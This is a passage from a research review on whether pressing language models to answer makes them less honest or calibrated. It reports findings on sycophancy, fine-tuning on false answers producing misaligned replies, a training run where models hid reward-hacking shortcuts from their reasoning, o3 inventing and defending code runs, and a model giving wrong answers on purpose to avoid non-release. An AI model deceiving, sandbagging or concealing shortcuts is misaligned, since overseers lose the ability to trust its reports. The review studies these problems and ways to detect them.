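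Different models may explain why the two control experiments produced conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their larger models, whereas Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion weights on nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more accuracy in any fine-tuning. If so, warmth could still explain the errors in the larger ones.

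A second experiment by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues partly supports the original claim. They wrote 4,803 training examples to match the later tests. Warm training on these examples changed accuracy little but lowered honesty on the MASK benchmark by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Training that used warmth only for emotional questions gave better results in each model. With the chat data, however, the warm versions were more honest than those trained on the original replies. Only 125 questions came from MASK, so some of these differences may be noise.

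### How a habit of agreeing spreads

A model can learn to agree with false claims from examples in which the user was right. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B on problems about common divisors in which the user always proposed a correct solution. They measured how often the model endorsed wrong solutions, both to these problems and on other tasks. The training data never rewarded false agreement, but the data also didn't teach the model to check the user's work.

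Training that rewards something other than agreement can also change how much a model agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes an experiment in which training either encouraged or discouraged each of 20 randomly chosen values. Encouraging "self-expression" led to more inappropriate agreement than discouraging it, while encouraging "clinical precision" led to less. The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether the scoring instructions for a value happen to favor agreement.

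Researchers disagree about how much ordinary training contributes to sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it can emerge from training on preferences between neutral replies. The full effect required at least 75,000 examples, and removing over 70% of the dataset didn't reduce it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models after each stage of training and traced most sycophancy to pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies. Preference training could still add to a tendency that began earlier.

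*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with a false claim and praising the user as separate behaviors, so a model trained to do one may not do the other.

### Training on false answers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found that training a model on wrong answers in one subject can make it less honest in others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on replies with mistakes in mathematics, medicine or computer code, and compared it with versions trained on correct replies. On the part of MASK that asks for facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. On DeceptionBench, another benchmark, the sycophancy rate was 16% (7 of 43 cases) after training on correct mathematics and 33% (14 of 43) after training on badly wrong mathematics. The DeceptionBench result is less certain because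 there were so few cases.

The results were mixed. Training on wrong mathematics did not reduce honesty on the disinformation part of MASK. The overall deception rate was 24.3% after training on subtly wrong mathematics, compared with 24.0% after correct mathematics and 26.9% before any of this training. When Hu and colleagues mixed mistaken medical answers into ordinary training examples, a share of just 1% lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B by a quarter. Yet Llama's deception rate was lower with 5% of such answers than with none. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports dishonesty from mixtures of 1–5%, but cautions that these experiments may not represent large-scale training on human feedback.

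Both benchmarks put the model in situations that encourage lying. A lower score could therefore mean that the model lies more readily in general, or only that it yields more easily to pressure.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) used open questions without that pressure. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport. The errors had five grades of severity, from small slips to nonsense such as an Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers had harmful content. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned replies, meaning those that expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. After training on wrong mathematics answers, 4% of replies were misaligned with the mildest errors and over 60% with the worst.

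The models hadn't entirely come to believe their answers. They stated falsehoods when replying freely, but still gave the truth a higher probability on multiple-choice versions. The results from a classifier trained on their activations were less clear, because it was worse at distinguishing the kind of falsehood they had learned from true statements. On 50 neutral questions, the models' activations also shifted towards patterns associated with dishonesty and overconfidence. This is some evidence that one fault can lead to others without pressure, although activations don't measure calibration.

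Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from training a model to say things it believes are false. To test this, they changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts on which the model strongly preferred the truth. They generated the false answers either by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, or by describing a world in which it was true. Training on the first kind of answer caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment also rose with how strongly the trained model still represented the truth, with the exception of one fact about Pluto.

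If they are right, training a model to invent a birthday, such as 3 July, should do less harm than training it to agree that the capital of France is London. The model has good reason to doubt the birthday but doesn't believe it is false. This is only an inference, because the experiments used facts the model already had beliefs about.

### Pressure in the later tests

The table compares what training favored with what the researchers measured afterwards.

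| Study | Training favored | Later measurement | Pressure during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Agreeing with wrong answers | Calibration on unrelated questions | None to agree, but no option to abstain |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A warm tone | Factual errors | None on plain questions; a stated false belief on others |
| Wichers and colleagues | Agreeing with correct solutions | Endorsing wrong solutions | The user's claim |
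| Hu and colleagues | Wrong answers in one subject | Honesty and deception | Situations that encourage lying |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Answers the model disbelieved | Misaligned replies to unrelated questions | None |

Two of the studies found clear harm without pressure, while Sahoo's, the only one to measure calibration, found no detectable change. This doesn't show that calibration is more robust than accuracy or honesty, because the training methods differed. The two studies that found harm fine-tuned models on example replies, which teaches the unwanted behavior directly. Sahoo's method could reinforce agreement only when the model happened to agree, which may have been rare.

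### Leaving the demand in the training text

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used instructions to produce false answers, then removed those instructions before training on the answers. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving such instructions in. This technique, called inoculation prompting, puts a request for the unwanted behavior before each training example, such as an instruction to make up a plausible answer or to please the user, and omits the request from the later test. They compared it with preventative steering, which adds the activation pattern for the unwanted behavior during training.

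The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on replies that contained inventions or flattery. The trained model then answered 20 new questions ten times each. The questions invited the same fault, but the model was not instructed to commit it. Another model scored how strongly each reply showed the fault, from 0 to 100.

| Fault | Before training | After ordinary training | With steering | With instructions |
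|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Making things up | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |

The habit of inventing answers therefore spread almost completely to new questions, but instructions to invent during training reduced the spread. This is probably because an invented reply is less surprising after a request for one, so training on it changes the weights less. In a parallel experiment with malicious replies, instructions to be malicious made the replies easier for the model to predict and reduced what it learned from them. Neutral instructions had no useful effect on either.

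A demand for an answer might then limit the lasting damage from training on that answer. In human experiments, forced inventions were also less likely to last than voluntary ones, but those experiments had a selection problem. Grant and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same replies with and without the instructions.

The protection against inventing was only partial. Qwen3 4B gave a similar result, scoring 56.3 with the instructions and 99.2 without them. Flattery may be easier to contain because a request for it makes the flattering words predictable, whereas a request to make up a date doesn't make the date predictable. Using one fixed instruction instead of several lowered the average sycophancy score to 5.6. But strong versions of either technique can also stop a model from learning harmless things in the same examples.

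Wichers and colleagues found that instructions asserting that the user was correct reduced false agreement on both the training task and others. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), warn that a model may instead learn to show the fault only when something in the context triggers it. Grant and colleagues saw signs of this with malicious replies. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) removed most of those that remained. A model that saw a demand before every invented answer in training might therefore invent less in general but still invent readily when a user insists on being given a date.

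## What released models show

The training experiments mostly used small open models, and the researchers tried to change one thing at a time. Observations of released models cover full-scale systems with all the training their developers gave them. But two released models can differ in size, data, rewards and standing instructions at once, so nobody can attribute a difference in their honesty solely to pressure to answer.

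Comparing one model before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) removes some of these differences. But post-training combines example replies, human preferences and rewards for correct work, and only some of these pressure the model to answer.

### Calibration before and after post-training

GPT-4 became less calibrated during post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 report on the model. On a set of multiple-choice questions, its expected calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. That is still a moderate error, an average gap of about seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, which ordinary users never see. We also can't tell from this comparison which part of post-training caused the increase.

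What users do see is wording. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether models sound as sure as they are. They split each reply into separate claims and scored it as:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |d − c|

Here d is how decisively the reply words a claim, from 0 to 1, and c is the model's confidence in the claim, estimated from how many of 20 further replies agree with it. The researchers averaged the results so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that sounds completely sure of everything scores about 0.5, because d is always 1 and c averages 0.5.

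Most of the 16 models did about that badly or worse. Without an instruction to express doubt, their average scores over ten sets of questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often worded answers almost fully decisively even when they were very unsure. They declined to answer no more than 5% of the time.

The table shows the models whose training stages can be compared. Tülu 3 starts from the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

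| Model | Training | No instruction | Best instruction to express doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pretraining only | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Post-trained by its developer | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining only | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Post-trained by its developer | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Example replies | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Preference training added | 0.40 | 0.53 |
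| Tülu 3 8B | Verifiable rewards added | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues conclude that post-trained models are more faithful than pretrained ones, and that Tülu 3 improved at each stage of post-training. However, Tülu 3 improved at every stage only when the prompt asked it to express doubt. Without that instruction, it got slightly worse at the last stage, and its scores at all three stages were below the pretrained Llama's. One developer's post-training raised a pretrained model's score and another's lowered it, so it is hard to generalize about post-training.

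Even the rise from 0.47 to 0.52 may not be an improvement, since a model can reach 0.5 just by always sounding sure. On another measure in the same study, the Instruct version of Llama looks worse than the pretrained one. Across the sets of questions, the pretrained model's average decisiveness rose and fell with its average confidence (correlation 0.65), while the Instruct version's did not (−0.09). Neither Qwen model showed a clear relationship.

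The instructions to express doubt raised every model's average score, though none got above 0.62. So the models had some information about their uncertainty that they didn't convey by default. Better numerical calibration did not help them convey it. Faithfulness fell to between 0.10 and 0.29 with two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy.

These results describe models from early 2025 or before. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how decisive the wording was, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, so small differences between models may not mean much.

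### The confidence that newer models state

A small study suggests that more recent models can report useful confidence when asked for a number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. The researchers dropped one question whose answer was disputed. Claude got 92% right and DeepSeek 91%. Both models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek), and their calibration errors were below 0.05.

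However, Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Each of DeepSeek's errors accounts for a ninth of the comparisons used to calculate its AUROC, so higher confidence in just one of those wrong answers could have lowered the figure by as much as 0.11. The questions were also easy for these models, whereas pressure to answer matters most on questions they can't answer.

The confidence that models reported depended partly on how researchers asked for it. When they asked DeepSeek in a separate request how likely its answer was to be true, its average confidence was 78%, at least 10 points lower than when it gave the number along with the answer, even though nobody had pressed it in between. GPT-4o's confidence also fell in the latitude experiment just from being asked again. If researchers compare a model's confidence before and after pressing it, part of any change could come from the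 way they asked. Even switching between two wordings of the same request moved 4–9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off.

Meyer and colleagues also checked how often three further attempts agreed with the first answer. All three repeated four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. This is a problem for using agreement to measure a model's knowledge. In the scoring used by Liu, Yona and colleagues, a model that makes the same mistake every time and states it as plain fact counts as faithful. That is a fair measure of whether the model's expressed confidence matches its actual confidence, but the user is still misled.

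Marking errors can also look like overconfidence, because a confident right answer that the key marks as wrong looks the same as a confident invention. Automatic marking put accuracy at 86% for DeepSeek and 88% for Claude until the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

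In the part of the study closest to the birthday example, DeepSeek made five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia contradicted only five of the 100 claims. DeepSeek's average confidence was 83% for those five and 92% for the claims Wikipedia supported, and it gave one of the false claims at least 90%. Five errors are too few for an estimate, but they show that a model can state its confidence in every claim and still give false ones high confidence.

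### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

The best current models make far fewer false claims when a test lets them abstain. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for a then unreleased Google model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The comparison needs a minimum like this because a model that always abstained would never hallucinate.

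A hallucination rate can be the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, or the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to get right. The distinction hardly matters for a model with around 50% accuracy when the rate is this low. Out of 100 questions, it would get 50 right, get four wrong under the first definition or two under the second, and abstain on the rest, which is more than 90% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. At higher accuracy the two definitions differ more, and only the second determines how often the model abstains on questions it can't answer.

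Developers now have some incentive to produce such models. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in its overall ranking and avoiding hallucinations 5%. If both are measured as shares of all the questions, a wrong answer lowers the score half as much as a right one raises it. A guess then raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is above one third, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong scoring rewards any guess.

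Avoiding hallucinations carries only 5% of the weight in the overall ranking, so a model's place in it is a poor guide to how often the model invents answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first version of the new ranking with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and a gap that small could come from any of the tests. Results from before October 2026 are not directly comparable with later ones, because Artificial Analysis removed some AA-Omniscience questions, added others and revised ambiguous ones.

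Models also make errors on questions they can usually answer. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding, because a model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Since these occasional errors don't come from missing knowledge, a model that contradicts itself once after a user presses it may just be showing ordinary inconsistency.

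A low error rate on a test that permits abstention is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when a user or a prompt forbids abstention, as GPT-5-mini's results showed. To learn whether the newest models recover afterwards, researchers would have to pressure them to answer and then measure the error rate again.

### Inventions that models defended

A 2023 court case resembles the birthday conversation. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in New York, repeatedly asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported his client's claim against the airline Avianca, and it invented several. When he later asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find it in two legal databases. It also said the other decisions were real.

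Schwartz had pressed for sources, and his later question did not demand any particular answer. But the earlier exchange was still in the transcript, so the own-answer effect could explain the reply without any lasting change in the model. We also have no comparable conversation in which ChatGPT offered a false case unprompted, so we can't tell whether it defended this one because of the pressure.

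Models sometimes invent actions as well as sources. In April 2025, the research nonprofit Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no way to run. When challenged, it justified the claim, for instance by blaming a wrong result on a copying error. The model that invented the time in Tokyo, by contrast, withdrew it when challenged. People tend to publish striking exchanges, so published examples can't show how often models defend what they made up.

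According to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000. The rise may be due as much to more lawyers using chatbots and more judges checking citations as to changes in the models. The tracker counts filings, so it also doesn't show what a chatbot would have answered if asked whether a citation was real.

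### Training pressure on written reasoning

Pressure during training can make a model less open about what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes direct evidence of this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. The figures concern shortcuts, meaning high scores earned without doing the task as intended.

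During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The last two findings are worse together than either is alone. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, from 100 to 126, the number that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The number it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

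In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This makes it more likely that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run, but two runs can differ by chance, and Google describes them only as comparable.

The pressure in this case was on disclosure. Nobody pushed the model to answer a question it couldn't answer, so the result doesn't show that forced guessing makes models dishonest. The result is still relevant because a reward can combine both kinds of pressure, for example if human raters marked down replies that admit doubt. Google's result suggests that a model trained on such ratings might learn to stop admitting doubt and keep guessing.

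Leaving something out of written reasoning is also different from lying when a user asks. Google's figures come from the training run, so they don't show whether the model would have denied taking a shortcut if asked directly, or would have become less open in ordinary conversation. A model that no longer writes "I'm guessing" might still say so if someone asked where the date came from.

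## Rewards for admitting doubt and separate honest reports

If a model can still report accurately which answers were guesses after developers have pushed it to answer, the pressure has not destroyed its ability to recognize them. Methods that get models to admit doubt can therefore help show whether the pressure did lasting damage, and might also repair it. The evidence is strongest when a method changes only the prompt, because further training might restore an ability the model had lost.

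### Confessions

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that earned a point by guessing 3 July could therefore earn a second reward by admitting the guess. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that 25% of the training included confessions.

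In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of faults. If the model had misbehaved in only 10% of cases, it would have left nearly half of its faults unconfessed. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, adds that the model confessed to at least half of its faults in 11 of 12 tests. It also gives these results for five tests of hallucination:

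| | Confessed to inventing | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contained an invention | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Reply contained no invention | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model thus confessed to 93% of its inventions, and falsely confessed in 21% of the replies that contained none. The four figures add up to only 95.3%, but even if the missing cases were all unconfessed inventions, the model would have confessed to 84% of its inventions. This is good evidence that a model can often identify its own inventions even though its main answers are still trained on ordinary rewards.

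It is less clear how the model identifies them. In one example, a user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their length, then confessed that the counts were wrong. It could have discovered this by counting the words afterwards, without knowing how it wrote them. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the confessing model also has access to its activations from the original answer. They had not yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's.

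Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to confess outright and less likely to say that it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, training changed little. If training had only made the model more willing to confess, false confessions would have increased too, so it probably made confessions more accurate. The exception was a test in which the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have prevented its release. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

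A model might also learn to deceive the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. If a false denial fools the grader half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time, and a specific admission is easy to check. In the word-count experiment, a weak model graded both outputs. As training went on, the main answers fooled it more often, while the confessions became more accurate.

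Commenters on the post by Barak and colleagues doubted that confessions would work for faults that are hard to notice. If a grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing a fault and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it, the model does better by keeping quiet. Someone who replied agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. This matters for invented birthdays, because a grader can't tell from a date whether the model recalled it or made it up.

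OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from real confusion, for instance when the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Confessions may therefore often miss false answers based on a learned association, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

Asking for a confession can pressure a model into inventing one. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four faults or biases that nobody had trained it to have, each on 18–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions to inventing citations may have been true, since ordinary models do that anyway. But it confessed to self-promotion almost as often, which suggests that it confesses readily in general. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an example in which a model with no implanted fault confessed to a specific one, with details that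 largely followed the wording of the question.

General questions about a model's habits work even worse. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read descriptions of situations and reported how they would behave. Their reports barely correlated with their actual behavior (0.04) and understated harmful behavior. It is therefore probably better to ask a model whether it guessed a particular date than whether it tends to guess dates.

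Training a model to confess may also change its ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, which is switched off while the main model answers. It also describes earlier work in which training models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions made them more likely to admit hidden aims.

### Moving the threshold with a prompt

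A prompt can make a model more selective without any training. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models about little-known subjects with a prompt that had three parts. It asked for a confidence level, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced a score of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Nobody actually awarded the points. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores more than abstaining when:

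p − (1 − p) > 0.4

This is true when p is above 0.7. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it had held back a right answer or a wrong one. The table converts their results for GPT-5 mini into numbers per 100 questions.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when forced to guess after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | not tested |
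| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 26 |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 | 9 |

With the full prompt, the model got 45 questions right if we include its forced guesses, the same number as with the question alone. The prompt didn't add knowledge, but it led the model to withhold 35 wrong answers, along with nine right ones. Since the prompt didn't change the weights, the model must already have had a usable signal of which answers were doubtful. By default, it answered at too low a confidence threshold to use that signal well. Without a comparison from before post-training, we can't tell whether the signal was once better.

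Applying a cut-off to the model's stated confidence worked slightly better than the I-CALM prompt for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers kept the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% under the prompt. The prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

GPT-5 mini also remained doubtful about the answers it was forced to give. It stated a confidence between 10% and 40% for most of the wrong ones, with a peak near 30%. However, it stated this confidence along with the guess, just after abstaining, so the result doesn't show what it would say if asked a neutral question later.

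The announced scores did not precisely control how confident the model had to be before it answered. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should have restricted the model to answers it was more than 99% sure of. About 42% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced that figure to 29%. Abstaining was then always the better choice, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. It seems to have responded to how prominent the reward for abstaining was, without working out the best policy.

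Telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make it abstain far too often. With this instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld more correct answers than it gave, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions.

### Rewards for abstaining when unsure

A prompt works only while it is present, so some researchers try to train the threshold into the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two models to answer questions from passages of Wikipedia. Their reward depends on how confident an answer is and how well the model does on other attempts at the same question:

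reward for answering = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

reward for abstaining = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the pieces of its answer. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The value q is the estimated probability that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered this question.

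In the earlier example of eight attempts at a birthday, two were right, three were wrong and three were "I don't know". Suppose the model gives every date with 90% confidence. Each right answer then earns 0.995 and each wrong one earns −1.405, whereas a wrong answer with 20% confidence would have earned −1.02. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, two right and three wrong answers make q about 0.66, so each abstention earns about 0.16.

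The average reward is −0.22, so training makes abstaining more likely. The right-or-wrong reward that Gao and colleagues used made it less likely. If the model had got four dates right and one wrong, each abstention would have earned −0.39, which discourages the model from withholding answers it usually gets right.

The next table shows Llama 3 8B's results on questions people had typed into a search engine, calculated from the rates in the paper.

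| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL: 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The model trained with CalibraRL made about a quarter as many errors as the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but gave only about half as many right answers. Right answers minus wrong answers came to 14.4 points for CalibraRL and 14.3 for TruthRL, so on these questions CalibraRL's more elaborate reward mainly made the model more cautious.

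Some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of questions. A Llama model trained only on trivia scored 9.7 points on the search queries by this measure, compared with −9.1 before training and 14.4 after training on search queries. On questions that required combining several documents, it scored −1.4, compared with −11.6 and 5.1.

Zhang and colleagues also report that expected calibration error fell by 31% on average. They measured it only on the questions each model answered, so it could have fallen partly because the models abstained where they had been most overconfident. They also measured confidence by the probability the models assigned to their words, not by the confidence the models stated.

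The reward in Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, serves a different purpose. Their small model learned from a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one nothing, and "I don't know" lost a point. (Every reply in the correct format also earned a point.)

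This reward teaches a model to recognize faulty questions, not its own ignorance. A computer scientist's birthday has a right answer, so a model that doesn't know it would score better by inventing a date than by abstaining. The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions is meant to prevent excessive abstention. Without it, the model declined 36% of answerable questions and 82% of unanswerable ones. With it, the model declined 20% and 68%. The gap was 46 points without the penalty and 48 with it, so the penalty mainly made the model less likely to abstain on either kind of question.

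The training as a whole made the model better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Before training, it declined 9% of the unanswerable questions and 19% of the answerable ones. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark it had not trained on, it went from declining 30% of unanswerable questions to 40%, but only from 15% to 17% of answerable ones. On another such benchmark, SelfAware, it declined 91% of unanswerable questions, up from 82%. Liang and colleagues give no figure for answerable ones, so that gain could have come from the model becoming more willing to decline questions of either kind.

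Models can learn to say "I don't know" without being able to explain what they don't know. When Liang and colleagues left out the initial fine-tuning on example replies, the model still declined 65% of unanswerable questions but gave a correct explanation for only 8.5% of them. The full training raised these figures to 68% and 55%. The model without the initial fine-tuning may have detected more faults in the questions than it could describe, but its refusals alone are weak evidence of this. Stated confidence needs similar caution, and Zong and colleagues don't assume that it faithfully reflects a model's internal uncertainty.

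### Training for self-consistency

Training could directly target the inconsistency of a model that gives a different birthday each time. Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) for scoring a model on how well its answers to related questions fit together. For example, they treat sycophancy as a difference between a model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

Consistency alone doesn't determine which answer the model settles on. It could become consistent by always saying "I don't know", which would expose the invented date, or by always saying "3 July", which would entrench it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training. They also note that calibration requires an outside source of truth, because a model's answers alone can't show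 which are right.

Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on models they had deliberately given faults. The models exploited flaws in a task's scoring less often in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. They suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. In contrast, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that it made ordinary models less sycophantic.

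The models' behavior before training probably explains the difference. Both studies included methods that train a model to respond to a leading prompt as it does to a neutral one. This helps if the neutral response is sound, but Africa and Mani started with models that were often sycophantic even without a leading prompt. In their comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points in the pretrained versions but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones.

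Consistency training should therefore help a model that says "I don't know" when nobody presses it and invents a date only on demand. If earlier training has taught the model to offer 3 July by default, the same method could make that answer harder to correct. Some false answers are stable from the start, like the errors that DeepSeek and Claude repeated in every attempt in the study by Meyer and colleagues. Agreement between attempts, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, also predicted correctness less well in that study than stated confidence did. Rewarding agreement would thus reinforce some errors as well as correct answers.

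Pres and colleagues also propose making a model's behavior consistent with how the model describes it. Developers can change the description to fit the behavior, so that a model that gives a different date on each attempt learns to say it is guessing. They can also change the behavior to fit the description, so a model that claims to know the date might learn to answer 3 July every time.

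## How to test for carry-over

No study found so far pressures a model into inventing answers, removes the pressure, and then compares the model's honesty and calibration with those of a model that nobody pressured. The experiment proposed here would do that. Nobody has run it, but many of its parts come from published studies. It requires a model whose conversations the researcher can save and restart, and one part also requires training the model. An open model with about 8 billion parameters would be enough for a first attempt.

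### Choosing the questions

The questions used for pressure should be ones the model can't answer correctly, so that giving an answer means making one up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces ConfabQA, a question set that covers four subject areas and includes well-known facts, obscure facts, and facts from after the model's training data ends. The obscure facts are the most useful because the model will usually fail to give them, even though they were probably in its training text. If all the unknown facts were recent, a model could learn to be cautious based only on a recent date in the question.

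A model may know the answer to an obscure question, so the researcher should screen every question. They can ask each one ten times in separate conversations with abstention allowed, and ten more times with a request for a best guess. A question qualifies if the model mostly abstains when allowed to and its guesses are scattered and nearly always wrong. Dutta and colleagues screened for questions the model could answer, keeping only those it answered correctly in two wordings. They kept between 1.5% and 21% of their 1,500 questions, depending on the model. A screen for questions the model can't answer will probably keep more. Using two wordings would also help here, because a model may recall a fact under one wording and miss it under another.

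The researcher also needs questions that the model can answer. Without them, a model that always said "I guessed" would appear to have perfect self-knowledge, and the researcher couldn't calculate discrimination, which compares right answers with wrong ones. The screening also supplies the "before" measurements. It takes place in separate conversations, so it leaves nothing in the context of the later ones.

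### Five groups

The researcher assigns the unanswerable questions at random to five groups, with ten questions from the same group in each conversation.

| Group | What the user does | Rival explanation that the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Refuses "I don't know" until the model gives an answer, then says "OK" | None (the other groups are compared with this one) |
| Free to abstain | Asks the same question and accepts any reply | Answering has the same effect whether or not anyone demands it |
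| Question seen | Asks the question, then withdraws it in the same message | The question itself plants the false idea |
| Another's answer | Reports the same false answer as a colleague's | Having the answer in the conversation is enough |
| Forced and confirmed | Demands an answer, then says "yes, that's right" | Approval causes the effect, and the demand alone does not |

The group that sees another's answer needs the same invented answers that forcing produces. For each question in this group, the researcher therefore first runs a separate forced conversation, only to obtain an answer. The researcher then copies that answer into a matching conversation where the user attributes it to a colleague, for example by saying that a colleague thinks the date is 3 July.

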